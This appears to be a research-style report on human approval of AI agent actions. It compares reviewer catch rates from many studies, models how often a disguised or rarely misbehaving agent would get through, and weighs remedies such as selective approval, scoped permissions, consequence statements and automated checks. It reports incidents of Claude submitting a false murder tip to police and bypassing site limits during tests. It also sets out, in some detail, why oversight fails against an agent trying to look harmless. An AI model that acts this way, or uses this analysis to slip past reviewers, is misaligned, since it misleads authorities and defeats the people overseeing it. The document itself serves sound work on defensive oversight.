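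*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry that they hadn't heard about the incident for months. In a statement, they pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

The tip was false and could have misled a detective, but there is no published evidence that Claude wanted to mislead the police or hide the tip from Anthropic. Claude seems to have treated the form as an exercise.

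No account mentions anyone having to approve the submission. An approval prompt might well have stopped it, because the action was easy to understand and obviously inappropriate. Most people in Yan's experiment refused to let an assistant post publicly that they were travelling, and sending the police a made-up murder tip is much worse. But a person who had to approve thousands of other example tasks first might have approved this one without checking it.

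*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also built an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. The agent therefore stops even if that person is slow or inattentive. However, the check can't stop actions it doesn't recognise, and a false murder tip sent through an ordinary web form might not look like an escape attempt.

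## What the catch rates imply for an agent trying to look harmless

The 2026 incidents can't show how often human approval would have stopped the agents, but experiments give a rough idea. Catch rates in those experiments mostly ranged from about 5% to 81%, so even the best-placed reviewers missed almost one harmful item in five.

### The measured rates

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful item | Disguised? | Warned? | Catch rate |
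|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts | Dangerous command | No | No | About 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Online participants | Hijacked agent's work | Yes | One-time notice | 8.6% noticed something |
| Anthropic | All 1,053 testers | Dangerous command | No | No | 13.6% |
| Oh and colleagues | 10 developers, 40 decisions | Insecure code from an altered assistant | Only by looking ordinary | No | 18% |
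| Braz and colleagues | 66 developers | Unchecked number | No | No | 21% |
| Li and colleagues | Online participants | Hijacked agent's work | Yes | Interrupting alert | 25% noticed something |
| Braz and colleagues | The same 66 developers | Unchecked number | No | Yes, after a first review | 32% |
| University of Minnesota | Linux maintainers | Flawed patches | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, 71 tasks | Silent defect | Only by passing the tests | Told the tests were limited | 39% |
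| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers, conventional prompt | Forbidden action | Only by looking ordinary | No | 45% |
| Yan | 34 everyday users | Overreach | No | No, but earlier questions gave hints | 60% |
| Braz and colleagues | 80 developers | SQL injection | No | No | 65% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers, consequence stated | Forbidden action | Only by looking ordinary | No | 76% |
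| Braz and colleagues | The same 80 developers | SQL injection | No | Yes, after a first review | 81% |

One result falls outside this range. In the checklist experiment, only 1 of 33 developers reported the logged password when nobody had mentioned security.

An average of these rates would mean little, because it would depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. The rates also measure different things. Anthropic's testers had to refuse a command, while the programmers facing silent defects had to fix them. Li and colleagues counted anyone who said they had noticed something unusual or weren't sure as catching the problem. Only 2.7% of the people who got the one-time notice could say what was wrong.

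In nearly all of these cases, the experimenters chose the harmful item in advance and the reviewers had little to lose by missing it. The rates differ partly because some items are much easier to recognise. Braz and colleagues planted two flaws with the same root cause, but developers were three times as likely to find the familiar one.

The share of harmful items probably affects catch rates too. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. That may be why people refused 45% of ordinary-looking requests but only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

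It can't be the whole explanation, though. The altered coding assistant suggested insecure code in every task, but developers with the generation tool, who were writing programs rather than checking them, rejected only 18% of it.

### One attempt and ten attempts

Suppose a reviewer has the same chance, *p*, of catching each harmful action, whatever happened before. The chance of catching at least one of *n* harmful actions is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On average, (1 − *p*)/*p* harmful actions go uncaught before the first catch.

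| Catch rate | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one catch in ten attempts | Average successes before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 40% | 19 |
| 13.6% | 86.4% | 77% | 6.4 |
| 39% | 61% | 99% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40% | Over 99.9% | 0.7 |
| 81% | 19% | Over 99.9% | 0.2 |

Approval is therefore better at exposing repeated misconduct than at stopping a single act. If an agent tried to copy private files ten times, reviewers as accurate as Anthropic's testers would probably catch it at least once, but usually only after several attempts had succeeded. If the agent needed only one command to delete a database with no backup, it would succeed against the same reviewers 86.4% of the time, and catching it later would not restore the data.

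Catching the agent could also take much longer than the average. The chance of at least one catch reaches 90% after 16 attempts at the 13.6% catch rate and after 45 at the 5% rate.

These figures also include every refusal as a catch, but someone who refuses for an unrelated reason hasn't exposed anything. Real Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers also refused 3% at random, only about 11% of them refused the dangerous command because they recognised the danger. The chance of exposure within ten attempts would then fall from 77% to 69%. For testers who had already seen 50 prompts, it would be about 19%.

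### When harmful prompts are rare

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and people refuse 3% of all prompts and catch 13.6% of the harmful ones. They would refuse 300 of every 10,000 prompts, and only about 1 refusal in 2,200 would concern a harmful prompt. Even if people caught every harmful prompt, it would be 1 in 300.

A company that sees a refusal in its records therefore has little reason to suspect the agent. An approval is even less informative, because it only lowers the chance that a given prompt is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11,200.

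Any one user would also take a long time to catch the agent. On average, a user refuses one in about 7.4 harmful prompts. When harmful prompts are this rare, that means one such refusal in about 73,500 prompts of all kinds. Someone who answers 100 prompts every working day would take almost three years to see that many.

A company with many users could find out much sooner. If 1,000 people each answered 100 prompts a day, together they would see ten harmful ones daily and refuse one or two. But they would refuse about 3,000 prompts in total, so somebody would have to work out which of those were harmful. Users who explained their refusals could save the company a lot of searching.

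The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented. A misaligned agent might attempt harm far more or less often, and nobody has a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

### Are the attempts independent?

The 77% figure assumes that a reviewer who has missed one harmful action is as likely as any other reviewer to catch the next. But some reviewers catch more than others. In the most extreme case, 13.6% of reviewers would refuse every dangerous command and the rest would refuse none. The catch rate for a single attempt would still be 13.6%, but an agent that made ten attempts in front of one randomly chosen reviewer would also have a 13.6% chance of being caught, rather than 77%.

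If each person's habits stay the same, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is between 14% and 77%. Anthropic's experiment can't narrow this range because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The uncertainty mostly disappears if a different, randomly chosen person reviews each attempt.

Nearly everyone in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues faced two silent defects, which allows a small test of whether resolving one predicts resolving the other. Sixteen participants resolved one and missed the other, and the totals imply that six resolved both and 13 resolved neither. If the two results were independent, we would expect about 18, five and 12, respectively. These numbers are close to the observed ones, so in this experiment a person's first result did little to predict their second. But only 35 people had two usable results, and they got feedback in between.

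Attempts can also be related because the harmful items are similar. If nobody recognises a certain kind of flaw, ten examples of it are no easier to catch than one, so the 77% figure is too high.

It also limits the value of a second reviewer. Suppose half of all flaws are like SQL injection and half are like the unchecked number, so that one reviewer catches 43% on average. Applying that average to two independent reviewers suggests they would catch 68%. But they would catch only 38% of flaws like the unchecked number, and if both relied on the same habits, the second might add nothing.

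A person and a model can also miss the same things, as Anthropic's testers and its automated check tended to.

### Does the catch rate stay the same?

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later, so the 13.6% refusal rate is too high for long sessions and too low for short ones.

Recent experience may matter even more. People resolved silent defects in 12 of 24 cases immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 after one correct task in between. On average, one flaw would get through before the first catch at the higher rate, and ten at the lower rate. If that small-sample difference is real, a catch rate measured with an unreliable agent overestimates how often people would catch flaws from an agent that nearly always does good work.

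Suspicion can raise the catch rate. A reviewer who notices something odd, without being sure that it is harmful, will probably read the next few prompts more closely. A calculation with a fixed rate then underestimates the agent's chance of being caught.

### From undisguised items to disguised ones

Most of the items in the table were not disguised, so their catch rates are probably too high for an agent that is trying to look harmless. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues hints at the difference. When the consequence was stated, people refused 33 of 40 requests that could be recognised as harmful on their own (83%) and 58 of 80 that could be recognised only from earlier steps (73%). With a full log of those steps, they refused 75% and 64%. The gap could be due to chance, and nobody had tailored the harder requests to the reviewers.

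Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence on active deception, because their hijacked agents presented manipulated results as ordinary work. But most of the tasks didn't ask for approval, so their 8.6% doesn't measure how often people would have refused an approval prompt. Every task also contained an attack, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have reported something odd about an honest agent.

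Disguising a harmful action may also make the first catch less likely but more useful, because a disguise is strong evidence of bad intent once a reviewer finds it.

Real stakes might raise catch rates. But the 77% catch rate seems more likely to be too high than too low for one reviewer facing a disguised agent, because people's fixed habits, long sessions and the disguise all make catching it less likely. We don't know how large these effects are.

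### The case for selective approval

A 13.6% catch rate is better than nothing, and some of the experiments had much higher rates, so these results are not a reason to stop having people approve agents' actions. The question is which decisions people should review and how those decisions should be presented to them.

The obvious change is to ask reviewers for approval less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every danger at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. With that number set at 25, referring all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while referring 64% of the actions let 42% through. The result that more requests can reduce safety follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and the simulation used no data from real reviewers.

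The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% when fresh. If they all stayed at 17%, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts would rise from 77% to 84%, but any single attempt would still get through 83% of the time.

Yan's experiment with people is less encouraging. Participants who got 10 prompts because a model had filtered out the rest blocked no more of the overreach than those who got all 18. There is no sign that fewer prompts made participants more careful, though the session may have been too short for anyone to get tired.

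#### Larger decisions and narrower permissions

Asking users to approve larger decisions may catch more deceptive actions, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests. But Anthropic didn't put dangerous steps into any plans, so there is no catch rate for plans to compare. Even then, approving a plan protects the user only if something stops the agent from departing from it.

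Another approach is to let an approval cover a limited group of later actions. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that lets a user allow, for example, file searches in one folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search elsewhere triggers a new one. In a test with 16 people, this removed 42% of the prompts. Participants chose a standing permission in 46% of decisions, compared with 13% when the only standing permission covered everything the tool could do.

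The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions, which included 291 cases of an agent going beyond what the user had already allowed. The new system flagged 278 of these cases, while Claude Code's automated check flagged six. The comparison favours the new system, because its designers decided what counted as going too far, and Claude Code's check is meant to catch dangerous actions, not actions the user hasn't already allowed. But it shows that a check can miss an action that is generally harmless but unwanted by the user.

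A flagged action is blocked only if the person reviewing it refuses it. If the system flagged 95.5% of harmful actions and people refused 60% of those, as in Yan's study, the combined catch rate would be 57%. If they refused 13.6% of the flagged actions, it would be 13%.

#### Plain statements of effect

The best tested way to improve the decision is to state the action's consequence, as the most successful display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did. But the median decision with that display took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for a conventional prompt, so 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes. Few people would tolerate that for routine commands, which is another reason to ask for approval of fewer of them.

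The statements in that experiment were always correct, but in practice software has to work out the consequence. When Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations (89%), but it did worse with incomplete records or against attacks adapted to it. If people refused 76% of the violations it detected, the two together would stop about 68% of violations, plus any that people caught without its help. A confident statement that leaves out the harmful part could make people less careful, but nobody has tested that on this display.

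#### Warnings

Telling reviewers what to look for helps most when they can check it easily. In the study by Li and colleagues, an interrupting alert raised the share of reviewers who noticed a problem from 6% to 40% for writing a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search. Choosing travel options and handling email took more work to check, and the share rose only from 8% to 15% for travel and from 9% to 15% for email.

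Warnings can also backfire. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts made them trust the system more, because they took the alerts as a sign that it was well protected. A warning about a specific action is probably safer than a permanent reminder to be careful, but the software can give one only if it detects something suspicious.

#### Automated checks first

An automated check can raise the share of harmful actions among those people review. Suppose a check flags 89% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's did in August, and 0.4% of harmless ones, as its March version did. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, about 1 flagged action in 46 will be. Reviewers would have far fewer prompts to read and much more reason to read them. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different versions and different sets of actions.

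However, letting people overrule the check too easily would be a mistake. If they refused only 54% of the harmful actions it flagged, as in Yan's study, the combined catch rate would fall from 89% to 48%. It makes more sense for the check to block clear dangers itself and leave people the cases it can't settle. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the software reported insufficient evidence for only eight of 240 actions, six of which were violations. Reviewing those eight would have taken a person very little time.

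Wang and colleagues found a published design that asks people only about risky actions and did well on both usefulness and security. But none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 had adopted it.

Automated checks miss attacks too. When Apollo Research retested Claude Code's strengthened check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

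#### Testing the reviewers

A company that relies on approval could measure its own catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the person overseeing it notices. Anthropic's experiment shows that errors can be planted safely in commands by changing only the text on the screen. Planted errors would also give reviewers the feedback they normally lack.

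A company would need to plant many prompts to measure its staff's catch rate precisely. If it planted 100 and staff refused 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Reviewers who know about the tests may also be more careful, so the measured rate would be too high for companies that don't run them. If a company keeps running the tests, that extra care is part of the benefit.
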